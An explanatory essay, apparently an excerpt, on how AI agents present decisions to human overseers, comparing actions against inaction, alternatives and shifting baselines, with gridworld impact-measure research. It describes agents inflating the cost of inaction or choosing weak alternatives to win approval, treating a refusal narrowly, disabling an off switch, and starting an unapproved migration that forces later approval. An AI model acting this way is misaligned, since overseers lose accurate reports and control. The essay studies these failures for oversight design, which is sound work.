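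The agent reports that deletion is better than inaction by 50p − 4 thousand dollars, where p is the outage probability, so adding 10 percentage points to p raises the apparent gain by $5,000. If the true probability is 5%, deletion is $1,500 worse than inaction. An agent seeking approval can make deletion look $16,000 better by reporting 40%.

If developers train the agent on whether overseers approve its requests, and overseers approve more often when the forecast for inaction is grim, training will tend to favour grim forecasts, even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Exaggerating the risk of deletion would make approval less likely, so the errors are unlikely to cancel out.

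Approving the action also hides the exaggeration. Once the agent has deleted the logs, the disk doesn't fill and the server stays up, as the agent said it would. Nobody finds out whether staff would have dealt with the problem at 07:00. An agent could build up an excellent record over years by predicting disasters and claiming to have prevented them, even if they would never have happened.

### Checking the forecast against refused requests

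Refused requests provide some evidence about the accuracy of the agent's forecasts. When the overseer refuses and leaves the disk alone, she can see whether the predicted outage happens. For her to check the forecast, the agent has to give a probability for a definite event by a definite time, such as "a 40% chance that the server goes down before noon", rather than a vague warning such as "the server may be at risk".

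Suppose the company has records of 100 refused requests in which the agent forecast a 40% chance of harm. If the forecasts were accurate, harm should have followed in about 40 cases, but it followed in 15. If the cases were independent, accurate forecasts would usually lead to a count between about 30 and 50, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

The simplest correction is to read this agent's "40%" as 15%. The expected loss from inaction tonight then falls from 20 to 7.5, and deletion's advantage falls from 16 to 3.5. An overseer who weighs all losses equally would still approve the deletion. One who counts harm double would now refuse, because 15% is slightly below her break-even point.

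A hundred cases give only a rough estimate of the rate. An approximate 95% confidence interval around 15% runs from about 9% to 23%, which corresponds to an advantage of under 1 to nearly 8. The whole interval is above the 8% break-even point, but its lower end is only about one percentage point above it.

The correction also applies only to forecasts like the ones she checked. The same agent may be quite accurate when it forecasts 90%, or when it forecasts something other than a full disk. And if its developers update or retrain it, the events it forecasts at 40% may happen more or less often than they did before.

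### Why refused cases are a biased sample

The 15% is the rate of harm among requests the overseer refused, which may differ a lot from the rate among all requests. She presumably refuses when she thinks the danger is small, and she may know things the agent doesn't, for instance that a careful colleague starts early on Tuesdays.

This can make an accurate agent look like an exaggerator. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, each with a forecast of 40%, and harm would have followed in 80 of them if everybody had left the disk alone. The forecasts are right on average. But the overseer is good at spotting the safe cases, so she refuses 100 requests in which harm follows 15 times and approves 100 in which it would have followed 65 times. The refusals look the same as those of the agent that exaggerated. If she then applied the correction to every request, she would treat a 65% danger as a 15%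 one in the cases she had been right to approve.

Her private knowledge is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the decision and the outcome. Richens and colleagues derive their results by assuming, for simplicity, that there are no unobserved confounders, but that assumption may not hold for a company's log of past approvals.

The overseer's actions after refusing can also distort the record. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 refused cases she archived the logs herself and no harm followed. All 15 outages then came from the 60 cases she left alone, a rate of 25%. That rate raises deletion's advantage from 3.5 to 8.5. The record therefore has to include what she did after each refusal as well as what happened. Even the 60 cases aren't a fair sample of inaction, since she probably left alone the ones that worried her least.

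The bias can also be in the opposite direction. An overseer might refuse mainly because the logs are valuable. If the servers with valuable logs are also the busiest, their disks may fill faster than most, making the refused cases more dangerous than average. Nobody can tell whether 15% is too low or too high without knowing why she refused.

If she recorded her reason and her estimate of the risk each time, an analyst could compare refused requests with approved ones that she had thought equally dangerous. Requests that lapsed because she was asleep or in a meeting are also useful, since her judgement of the danger didn't cause them to lapse. They are imperfect evidence, though, because requests that lapse at night may come from quieter servers than those that lapse during the day.

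The cleanest way to check the forecasts is to pick some requests at random and do nothing about them, whatever the overseer thinks. Random choice keeps her private knowledge from affecting which requests are tested, but it lets some preventable harm happen. If the 40% forecast is right, each deletion withheld has an expected cost of $16,000, so withholding ten would cost $160,000 on average. A company would do better to run the test on small decisions, such as whether to clear a disk on a machine that nobody needs before Monday, though an agent that forecasts those accurately might still exaggerate when more is at stake.

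## Comparing the action with real alternatives as well as with nothing

Even when the agent's forecast is accurate, beating inaction is a weak test. Leaving the old logs alone has an expected cost of $20,000, so any remedy that costs less will pass. Deleting them would pass at $4,000, but so would renting a replacement server for the night at $19,000. Archiving the logs would cost $2,000 and waking an engineer would cost $3,000, both less than deletion.

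The test also gets easier to pass as the situation gets worse. If the routine clearing had stopped and the outage were certain, inaction would cost $50,000 and the agent could justify a remedy costing $49,000. Deletion would be $46,000 better than doing nothing but still $2,000 worse than archiving. A large gain over inaction mostly reflects the size of the problem, which counts in favor of every remedy that works.

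### Three foils for one proposal

An agent can compare its action with doing nothing, with the best plan that omits the action, or with what the overseer expected it to do. For the disk, these comparisons give three different results.

| Foil | What it means for the disk | What the overseer learns | Deletion compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Leave the old logs alone and keep up the routine clearing | Whether the problem is worth dealing with tonight | $16,000 better |
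| Best plan without the action | Archive the old logs | Whether deletion is necessary | $2,000 worse |
| The option she expected | Wake an engineer, if that is what she would have done | Why the agent disagrees with her | $1,000 worse |

Sometimes these comparisons are the same. If the archive is full and no engineer can be reached, the best plan without deletion may be to leave the logs alone. Showing that deletion is better than doing nothing is then as hard a test as the agent can face. The overseer may also have expected archiving, in which case two of the rows are the same.

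The option she expects can be a bad one. She might assume that restarting the server will free enough space, when it will free almost none. The report should still include the restart, because otherwise she may refuse the deletion and choose a restart that doesn't help.

### Planning again without the action

To find the best plan that omits an action, an agent can forbid the action and plan again. Krarup and colleagues, who found that people often ask why a plan uses an action rather than not using it, built a program that answers the question this way. In their example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to deliver two pallets to two shelves, and somebody has to prepare each shelf first. The planner's solution takes about 20 minutes. Once Tom has prepared both shelves, he drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2, where he has nothing to do, and a user might well ask why. The program answers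 in four steps:

1. It turns the question into a constraint, which is that Tom must not drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2.
2. It writes the constraint into the planning problem. It adds the fact "Tom has not made this trip", which is true at the start and becomes false if he makes the trip, and it adds to the goal that this fact must be true at the end.
3. It gives the altered problem to the same planner, then checks that the new plan is valid under the original rules.
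4. It shows the user both plans side by side, with their costs and with the differences in colour.

The new plan takes about 23.5 minutes. If Tom can't move on to shelf 2, he blocks Jerry at shelf 1, so he has to go back and fetch the second pallet himself. Tom's apparently pointless trip to shelf 2 saves three and a half minutes by letting Jerry through.

The goal throughout is to get both pallets to their shelves, so the planner can never return a plan in which the robots stand still. The comparison shows what the trip contributes to the delivery, assuming that the delivery is worth making.

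In the server example, the agent's goal is to keep the server running through the morning. If the agent rules out deleting the old logs and plans again, its next plan is to archive them, which costs $2,000. If it also rules out archiving the logs itself, its next plan is to wake an engineer, which costs $3,000. It is left with inaction, which costs $20,000, only if it rules that out too and has no other plan that secures the goal.

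The new plan is better than the original, so the agent has no good answer to "why delete the logs?" and should change its proposal. This can happen with dedicated planners too. Krarup and colleagues added randomly chosen constraints to standard test problems and found that, on the harder ones, many of the new plans were better than the originals. In one case, replacing a single action shortened the plan by about a third. A planner with limited time often returns a mediocre plan, and a constraint can lead its search to a better one. It is therefore worth planning again before the agent submits a proposal, even if nobody will ask about it.

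A failed search is harder to interpret. The researchers forbade one action in each of 120 test problems, and the planner found no plan for 30 of them within its time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Twenty of those failures came from two small problems about scheduling a space station crew, where every attempt failed. The forbidden actions may have been necessary, but the planner never proved that any of the problems was impossible. An agent in this position should write "I searched for three minutes and found no other way" rather than "there is no other way", because it doesn't know that none exists.

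The agent also has to decide how much to forbid. Krarup and colleagues' method bans one action with particular objects, such as one robot's trip between two named shelves. With a similarly narrow ban on deleting one log file, the agent might plan to delete the file next to it, and with a ban on deleting anything itself, it might plan to schedule a script that deletes the files. For the comparison to be useful, the constraint has to cover everything the overseer would regard as the same act. "No old log is lost" comes closer to doing this than "do not run this command".

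Showing two plans side by side doesn't fully explain the difference between them. In a second user study, Krarup and colleagues gave ten volunteers the version with costs and coloured differences and another ten a version that only put the plans next to each other. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 in the first group and 3 in the second. The reported p-value is about one in ten million, which is hard to get from 20 people without counting each answer as independent evidence, so the result is less certain than it looks. Several people in the first group wanted reasons as well as differences. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". For Tom's trip, that argument could be one sentence saying he would otherwise block Jerry.

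### What a refusal brings about

An agent may also plan again without the forbidden action when the overseer refuses its request, because it still has the job of keeping the server running. Whether it does depends on whether the software around it ends the job after a refusal or lets the model look for another option.

If the agent already has permission to archive logs, it will archive them when the overseer refuses the deletion, at an expected cost of $2,000. A report that compares deletion only with inaction gives her the impression that refusing would cost the company $16,000, when it would save $2,000.

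She may not be sure what will follow. Suppose that after a refusal there is a probability q that nobody does anything, and that otherwise somebody archives the logs. The expected cost of refusing, in thousands of dollars, is then

20q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 18q

Approving the deletion carries a loss of 4, so refusing is better as long as q is below 1/9, or about 11%. An overseer who is at her desk and can follow up on the request should probably refuse. If she is about to board a plane and the agent will stop and wait for her, approving may be better.

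The overseer therefore needs to know what the agent would do if she refused as much as she needs the forecast for inaction, and the agent can know its own next step much more easily. It can write, "If you refuse, I will archive the logs instead", or "If you refuse, I will leave the logs alone until you tell me what to do." In the second case, inaction accurately describes what follows a refusal. But the agent could usually have offered to archive the logs, so an overseer who sees only "approve the deletion or risk an outage" should ask why those are the only choices.

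If an agent treats a refusal as a ban on only one exact deletion command, it may propose a slightly different deletion five minutes later or, if its permissions allow, carry one out without asking. Before it plans again, it should tell the overseer how broadly it has interpreted her refusal, for example as "no deletion of any log older than a month".

### Predicting the option the overseer expected

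The option the overseer expects is harder to find by planning, because it depends on what she believes. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tried predicting it from other people's choices. Participants had to pick the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. The researchers used choices people made without help to train a model of what a layperson would probably pick. They then wrote explanations that compared the AI's suggestion with that prediction.

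One character, Natalie, is 62, does little exercise, likes indoor group activities and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. In the contrastive explanation, participants read that many people would choose resistance training for her but that the AI suggested pilates. They also read that resistance training may build more muscle but that pilates does more for flexibility. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates and mentioned no other exercise.

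The researchers recruited 800 adults in the United States and kept 628 for the analysis. They assigned each person at random to one of five conditions. One group had no AI, and another saw one-sided explanations. The other three groups saw contrastive explanations, in which the foil was the predicted choice, a random exercise or the participant's own answer. Everyone solved five problems alone, then 14 with the help their condition provided, then another five alone. The researchers measured skill by performance on the last five problems, adjusted for performance on the first five.

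People who had seen predicted foils got 47% of the final problems right, compared with 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had no AI. The 8-percentage-point gain over one-sided explanations is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a problem out of five. People who had seen random foils got 41% right, and the difference between that and 47% could plausibly be chance, so there is some doubt about how much the prediction itself contributed. While people had help, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. People got 56% right with predicted foils and 58% with one-sided explanations, compared with 31% for those who had no AI.

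The contrast did not make people better at rejecting bad advice. The researchers made the AI wrong on four of the 14 problems, and people followed the wrong suggestion 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues think the foils may be the reason. On those four problems, the foil was even worse than the AI's suggestion, so participants compared two poor options and took the better one. An overseer who sees deletion compared only with inaction is in much the same position, since archiving is better than both.

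The experiment is limited in other ways. It used one task, people recruited online and a simulated AI, and it measured skill within the same session. The explanations contained true facts about exercise, so the experiment did not test what people would learn from false ones. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI help but not from the group without it, which may exaggerate the benefit of having help. This difference matters less for the comparison between predicted foils and one-sided explanations, because the filter applied to both groups. None of the conditions compared a suggestion with doing nothing.

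### Asking the overseer instead

Instead of predicting which option the overseer expects, an agent could ask her what she would do. In the experiment, using the participant's own answer as the foil led to a final score of 43%, not significantly different from the scores with predicted foils or one-sided explanations. But these participants felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw a predicted foil before they decided.

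Asking people for their own answers first didn't protect them from bad advice either. They followed the AI's wrong suggestions 59% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues note that in earlier studies people relied less on wrong advice if they had made up their own minds first. They suspect the effect disappeared here because each explanation was an argument against the person's own answer, which made it more persuasive. An agent that asks an overseer for her view and then argues against it may therefore talk her out of a correct one.

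The agent can ask earlier, before it has a decision to defend. When the overseer first gives it the job, she can tell it what she would want done about a full disk. Many companies also have written instructions for such problems, and Buçinca and colleagues suggest using established guidelines as the foil where they exist. If the instructions for a full disk begin with "move old logs to the archive", the agent knows what to compare deletion with at 22:00 without waking anybody. The instructions may be out of date, but the overseer can judge that more easily than she can judge the agent's guess about what she was thinking.

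### Which alternatives count as foils

Without instructions or an answer from the overseer, an agent needs a rule for which alternatives are worth considering. Winikoff gives one for agents whose options form a tree. At some points in the tree, the agent chooses one branch. At others, it has to complete every step in a sequence or set. An action is a valid foil if the agent didn't do it, if a choice separates it from the action the agent took, and if each of the two could come first on its own branch.

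In the coffee example, the agent fetches its own staff card so that it can get coffee from the kitchen. Borrowing a colleague's card and setting off for the coffee shop are both valid foils. Paying at the shop is not a valid foil, because the agent would have to get there first, and neither is walking to the kitchen, because that is the next step of the same plan. Winikoff explains that the rule is a shortcut, because checking directly whether one action could have replaced another would mean exploring the possible courses of events.

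Applied to the server, the rule would pick out archiving and waking an engineer, but only if somebody had put them in the tree.

Naming one foil keeps the answer short. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and compared the full explanation of each action with the contrastive ones. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median length of its contrastive versions stayed roughly the same as the full explanation grew. Contrastive explanations therefore shorten the answer most for complicated agents, whose full explanations are the hardest to read.

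People didn't always prefer the shorter, contrastive explanations. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. They preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full explanations in two, and had no significant preference in the other two. People given contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those given full ones, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. But both systems behaved sensibly, so the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would help an overseer notice a bad proposal.

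In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, a robot flipped a pancake. The contrastive version explained why the robot used a spatula rather than tossing the pancake, but left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have considered tossing a likely alternative. If they were wondering why the robot flipped the pancake *now*, they were comparing flipping with waiting, which is a form of doing nothing, and the explanation left out the fact they needed. The disk report has the opposite fault because it justifies acting tonight but never mentions archiving.

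### Placebo and best existing treatment

Medical researchers have long had to choose between comparing a new treatment with nothing and comparing it with a real alternative. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of ethical principles for medical research, requires them to test a new treatment against the best proven one, with two exceptions. They may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists, or if there are compelling scientific reasons to do so and the patients who miss out on the best treatment face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm.

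This rule exists partly to protect patients in the trial. That reason doesn't apply to a decision report, because the agent only has to forecast what would happen if it did nothing, and nobody has to go without a working server.

The scientific case for a placebo applies more directly. A 2000 international guideline for drug trials, *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials*, points out that when a new drug does as well as an established one, both may have worked or neither may have. Established drugs sometimes fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. Researchers can tell which happened by adding a third group that takes a placebo.

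A report that compared deletion only with archiving would have a similar gap. Archiving is $2,000 cheaper, so it would look like the right choice even if staff were certain to fix the disk in the morning. In that case inaction would cost nothing, so the agent should leave the logs alone. The overseer needs both comparisons to decide whether to act and how.

The guideline also warns about unfair comparisons. Researchers can make a new drug look good by comparing it with too low a dose of the older one. An agent can similarly make its proposal look good by comparing it with a badly planned alternative, such as archiving the logs over a slow connection when a fast one is available.

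### How many foils to show

One objection is that an overseer who handles dozens of requests a day won't read a long list of alternatives. Some evidence supports this. In two of Winikoff's six scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none, and Winikoff speculates that explanations that are too long or complex may reduce confidence. But neither that study nor the one by Buçinca and colleagues varied the number of alternatives, so any limit on how many to include is a matter of judgement.

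Most reports need to compare the action with only two alternatives, doing nothing and the best plan that omits the action. The agent should add the option the overseer expected if it has good evidence of what that was and the option differs from the other two. Each comparison needs only a sentence giving the difference in cost and the main reason for it. Anything else the agent considered can go in a list that the overseer can open.

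Suppose the agent still proposes deletion because it can't write to the archive. It might report, "Deleting the old logs saves an expected $16,000 compared with leaving them in place. Archiving them would save $2,000 more than deletion, but I don't have write access to the archive. Waking the on-call engineer would save $1,000 more than deletion, and I can do that now." An overseer who reads this will probably grant the access or tell the agent to wake the engineer. If she had seen only the first sentence, she would probably have approved the deletion.

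### Keeping the agent from choosing weak foils

If developers train an agent on whether overseers approve its requests, it may learn to choose alternatives that make its proposals look good, just as it may learn to exaggerate the harm of inaction. The overseer can limit this by fixing in advance how the agent chooses alternatives. Asking for "the cheapest plan you can find that loses no logs" gives the agent less room to pick a weak alternative than asking for "a reasonable alternative". A company can go further and give the search to a separate planner that receives the goal and the ban on deletion but is not rewarded when the original proposal succeeds.

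A strong alternative can still look weak if the agent overstates its cost. A break-even figure makes this easier to catch, as it does with errors in the forecast for inaction. Archiving is better than deletion unless it costs more than $4,000, twice the estimate. If the agent claimed that archiving would cost $5,000, an overseer who knew roughly what the last few archiving jobs had cost would have reason to check the claim.

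Overseers can also check the agent's comparisons by looking at what happens after they refuse an action. If they keep finding better options than the agent's "best plan without the action", the agent is either searching poorly or picking weak alternatives to make its action look good. The rate among refused requests will overstate the problem, because an overseer is most likely to refuse when she already knows of a better option.

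A company can correct for that by having a second planner look for cheaper alternatives to a random sample of all requests, including approved ones. This is much less risky than testing the forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing, because the planner can look for a cheaper alternative to deleting the server without anyone changing it.

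## Choosing the date from which change is measured

Suppose the server agent also decides how long the company keeps its logs. In January the company keeps them for 90 days. The agent notices that nobody has opened the oldest ones and proposes to shorten the period by 10%, to 81 days. The overseer agrees. Every month the agent proposes another 10% cut, comparing it with doing nothing, which means leaving last month's setting alone, and the overseer agrees each time. All twelve reports accurately show a 10% cut. After twelve months the company keeps its logs for only 25 days (90 × 0.9¹² ≈ 25.4), a 72% cut that appears in none of the reports.

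The proposals even look milder over the year when counted in days, because the first removes nine days of logs and the last removes fewer than three.

The baseline changes every month. AI safety researchers studied this problem mostly between 2018 and 2021, while designing impact measures.

### The penalty and three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the impact penalty in a general form. An agent that takes action aₜ in state sₜ receives

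r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows the action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state for the same moment. The function d measures how far apart the two states are, and β sets how heavily that distance counts. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

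| Baseline | In symbols | What the agent compares the present with |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′ₜ = s₀ | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾ | The world as it would be now had the agent done nothing since it began |
| Stepwise inaction | s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | The world as it would be now had the agent done nothing in place of its latest action |

The number in brackets is the step at which the agent stops acting. "Doing nothing" here means that the agent is deployed but takes a no-op at every step.

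For the twelfth cut in log retention, the first two baselines are both 90 days and the stepwise baseline is 28 days. Researchers adopted the stepwise baseline because the other two had led agents to behave badly, although it looks like an obvious mistake in this case.

### Interference and offsetting

In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test cases, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent crosses the restaurant on an unrelated errand. When the customer eats the sushi, the world permanently changes from its starting state, and a penalty based on that state applies to the agent. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Preventing changes that other people or nature would have brought about is called interference. The inaction baseline removes this incentive to interfere, because the customer also eats the sushi in the world where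 the agent does nothing.

Krakovna later gave a more exact test in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. If the agent has no task reward to earn, following the baseline policy should be the best it can do. An agent that could score better by, for example, taking people's lunch has an incentive to interfere.

The inaction baseline has a different fault. In a second test case, the belt carries a vase that will smash when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. So once the agent has collected its reward, it is penalized at every later step because the vase is still whole, and it can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing one's own earlier effects to return towards the baseline is called offsetting.

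With the stepwise baseline, the agent gains nothing by breaking the vase after lifting it off. Doing nothing at that point would leave the vase intact, so an intact vase is now the baseline.

### What the agents did in simple simulations

Krakovna and colleagues tested these predictions in gridworlds, small simulations in which an agent moves from square to square. They combined each baseline with three ways of measuring distance from it:

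- Unreachability is 1 − R(sₜ; s′ₜ), where R is 1 if the agent is already in the baseline state, smaller the more steps it needs to get there, and 0 if it can't.
- Relative reachability looks at every possible state s and averages max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0), the amount by which s has become harder to reach than it would be from the baseline.
- Attainable utility, proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses a set of arbitrary goals instead of states and averages how much the agent's ability to achieve each has changed.

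The researchers also ran versions that ignored how many steps it takes to reach a state, and versions that counted gains as well as losses. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant the behaviour they wanted, and 0 meant the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

| Test | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
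|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | The agent interferes under relative reachability and attainable utility | No interference | No interference |
| Vase | No offsetting | The agent offsets under five of eight penalties | No offsetting |

In both tests, an agent penalized against a badly chosen baseline scored lower than an agent with no penalty. The agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase, because it had no reason to touch the dish or to put the vase back. Agents whose penalties failed outright scored 0.

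Unreachability was an exception in the sushi test, where it didn't cause interference because the agent could never recreate the exact starting position. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and gave no guidance, which Krakovna called an artefact of the gridworld. In the vase test, two penalties counted only irreversible losses, so the agent had nothing to offset because it could always put the vase back. A third penalty avoided offsetting some of the time, probably because training had not settled.

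A third test, with a box, shows that the measure of change matters as well as the date. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or to one side, where it could still be moved. Unreachability failed with all three baselines because it gives the maximum penalty to anything irreversible, so it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. The other two measures succeeded with all three.

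The experiments are better evidence that a penalty fails than that it works. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that gave the best behaviour, judged by a score hidden from the agent. A penalty that failed even then probably wouldn't work at any value of β, but one that succeeded might do worse if nobody knew how to set β. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which no server agent has.

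The starting state can be a better baseline than inaction. In another gridworld, agents could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop them before they reached their goal. No agent disabled it when the penalty measured change from the starting state, but some did when the penalty used the inaction baseline and counted only lost options. Krakovna and colleagues had no results of their own for the stepwise baseline in this gridworld.

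### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline measures change from only one step back, so in its simplest form it misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would have broken no matter what the agent did in the last step, so the agent receives no penalty.

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing more. The agent runs one forecast from the state it has produced and another from the state it would have produced by doing nothing. The vase breaks only in the first forecast, so the agent is penalized when it lets go of the vase. An early version compared the two forecasts at a single future moment and missed any effects after it. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every future moment, giving less weight to distant ones.

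Rollouts don't solve the problem when the task itself requires the agent to set something dangerous in motion. Victoria Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), made this point with two examples in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. In the first, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shops. Once the door is open, leaving it open is the default, so the agent has no reason to close it. In the version that Lindner and colleagues retell, wind could come in and knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel the penalty.

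The second example is a car that has to drive along a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving by itself, and further on a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. With the rollout, the agent incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian, D, when it accelerates, because a car that nobody stops will hit her. When the car reaches the light, driving on counts as doing nothing and adds no penalty, while braking changes the outcome and may well add a second one. The total penalty is D if the agent drives on and at least D if it brakes, so it runs the light. A very large D might deter it from setting off at all, but would still give it no reason to brake.

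The inaction baseline handles this case correctly. The pedestrian is alive in a world where the car never left, so the agent incurs D only if it hits her.

Closing the door and braking at the light are both examples of offsetting, so offsetting can't always be bad. Lindner and colleagues distinguish two kinds of effects. The agent should undo the effects of steps toward the goal, such as an open door, but leave alone the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as an unbroken vase. Getting an agent to tell them apart is hard. Krakovna and her interviewer, Daniel Filan, discussed an agent that builds a nuclear power plant. It should clean up the pollution but not take away the electricity, and a designer would struggle to list every good consequence in advance.

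Vika suggests going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose reward by breaking the rescued vase. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task might also make it ignore the harm that the finished task causes. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off.

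She also suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. In the interview she said this "feels a bit hacky" and that she had no good answer. By then she had changed her mind about the stepwise baseline, which her earlier experiments had supported.

### Whether the stepwise baseline is inconsistent over time

Stuart Armstrong, Levinstein's co-author, commented under Vika's post that it shows the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. A time-inconsistent agent ranks the same future actions differently at different times, so it may later do something that it would earlier have tried to prevent. Hitting the pedestrian is an enormous effect when measured from the start of the drive, but no effect when measured from the moment before the crossing.

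That is a serious defect in a measure of impact, but it doesn't mean the agent will change its plan. As Vika notes, the stepwise penalty depends only on the current situation, not on the path to it. An agent that adds up all its future penalties can therefore foresee at the start that it will run the light, and it has no reason to stop itself later, since braking would not remove the penalty D it has already incurred. An agent changes its plan if it replans at every step and measures the whole new plan from the present moment. Any baseline can cause this if the agent keeps restarting it. A follow-up to Vika's post is titled *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, so the complaint isn't confined to the stepwise version.

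The overseer in the log example makes the same mistake as an agent that keeps resetting its baseline. In January she would probably have refused a cut from 90 days to 25, but over the year she approves the same reduction in twelve smaller cuts.

### When doing nothing has many possible outcomes

All three baselines are single states, which is awkward when chance plays a large part. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Some levels contain "spawners", which create new cells at random, so two runs in which the agent does nothing can end quite differently.

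They therefore compared distributions. They ran each level for 1,000 steps after the agent had finished and recorded how often each square held each type of cell. They did the same for a copy of the level in which the agent had never acted, then calculated how far cells would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Even two runs without any action by the agent differed by about 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells, so an agent that scores 10% on those cells may have done nothing to them.

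Wainwright and Eckersley used the starting-state baseline because it takes little computation, and their training results confirm its fault. They penalized agents for every cell that differed from its original value. In levels with spawners, the agents tended to destroy the spawners rather than let new patterns grow. They also disturbed the randomly growing patterns more than agents with no penalty did.

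Averaging over possible outcomes also has a drawback, which Krakovna raised in the interview. If there is a 10% chance that somebody walks in and eats the sushi, the agent should leave the dish alone when that person would have come, and should not destroy it when they wouldn't have. The average doesn't show which case the agent is in. Her method uses the same random numbers for the world where the agent acts and the one where it does nothing, which works in a simulation but has no clear equivalent on a real server.

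In a decision report, a range is a practical way to state what the agent expects to happen if it does nothing. For example, an agent may expect the disk to be 98% full at 07:00 if it leaves the old logs alone. If that figure usually varies by a point or two from night to night, a disk that is 97% full is no evidence that the agent's actions had an effect.

### Work since 2021

Researchers have continued to use the stepwise comparison despite these objections. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, chose it because it doesn't penalize an agent repeatedly for one action and doesn't penalize it for doing nothing. In their gridworld, an agent walks to a goal past large vats, some with a person trapped inside. It can smash a vat but can't mend it.

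The second reason turned out to have a drawback. In one layout, an agent that cared only about reaching its goal freed the trapped person 98.7% of the time, because the vat was in its way. When the researchers added the stepwise penalty, the agent walked round the vat and the rate fell to 0.3%. The rate rose to 99.8% once they also rewarded the agent for improving other people's situation. The grid is only seven squares by five, but the result fits the general point that an agent incurs no penalty for leaving someone in danger when the penalty is measured from inaction.

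*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also describes a comparison with a baseline action taken in the current state. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for harm relative to a reference action, which a designer can fix in advance or take from an existing policy. Neither the baseline action nor the reference action has to be a no-op. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to use as a baseline the results an agent would achieve if it handed every decision to a human.

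Some recent tests of language-model agents don't compare the outcome with an imagined world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures whether agents go beyond what the user authorized. Across 201 office tasks and 11 models, agents caused unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Permission is a convenient reference point for an overseer because she can look up what she approved. But such a test can't catch the twelve cuts in log retention, because she authorized every one.

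### The same faults in explanations

The experiments show what agents learn to do under a penalty, and none included a report to an overseer, so applying their results to explanations is an inference. The inference is plausible because a decision report also presents an action as a difference from some baseline, and the wrong baseline distorts that difference in the same ways.

An agent that measures change from the date it was installed can make interference with later work look like repair. Suppose a disk was half full when a company installed the agent in January, and in March a team added a database it needs. The agent could propose deleting part of the database and write, "This brings the disk back towards its normal level." That sentence is accurate, but it presents the team's legitimate work as damage.

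A report that compares only final states can leave out actions the agent later reversed. If the agent opens a port in the firewall at 22:00 and closes it at 23:00, the server ends up as it would have been had the agent done nothing, so the report would show no change. Closing the port was right, but the overseer would never learn that the server was exposed for an hour. The agent should list what it did and undid, even when the two cancel out.

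If change is measured from the moment the overseer asks, delayed effects that the agent set up earlier go unreported. For example, at 22:00 the agent might schedule a script to delete the old logs at midnight. If the overseer asks at 23:00 what it is doing, the agent can answer that it is leaving the scheduled jobs alone. Measured from 23:00, the deletion is part of the default trajectory, so the agent counts as having done nothing. The agent should have reported the expected cost of $4,000 at 22:00, and if it didn't, the cost isn't reported at all.

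### A migration the agent left half done

An agent can also justify a step by comparing it with doing nothing, even when only the agent's own earlier steps made it necessary. Suppose an agent starts moving the customer database to a new server without asking, and gets halfway. New orders now go to one server while old records remain on the other. The agent then asks the overseer for permission to finish.

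| Option | Expected cost from here |
|---|---|
| Stop halfway | $30,000, from failed orders |
| Move everything back and keep the old server | $6,000 |
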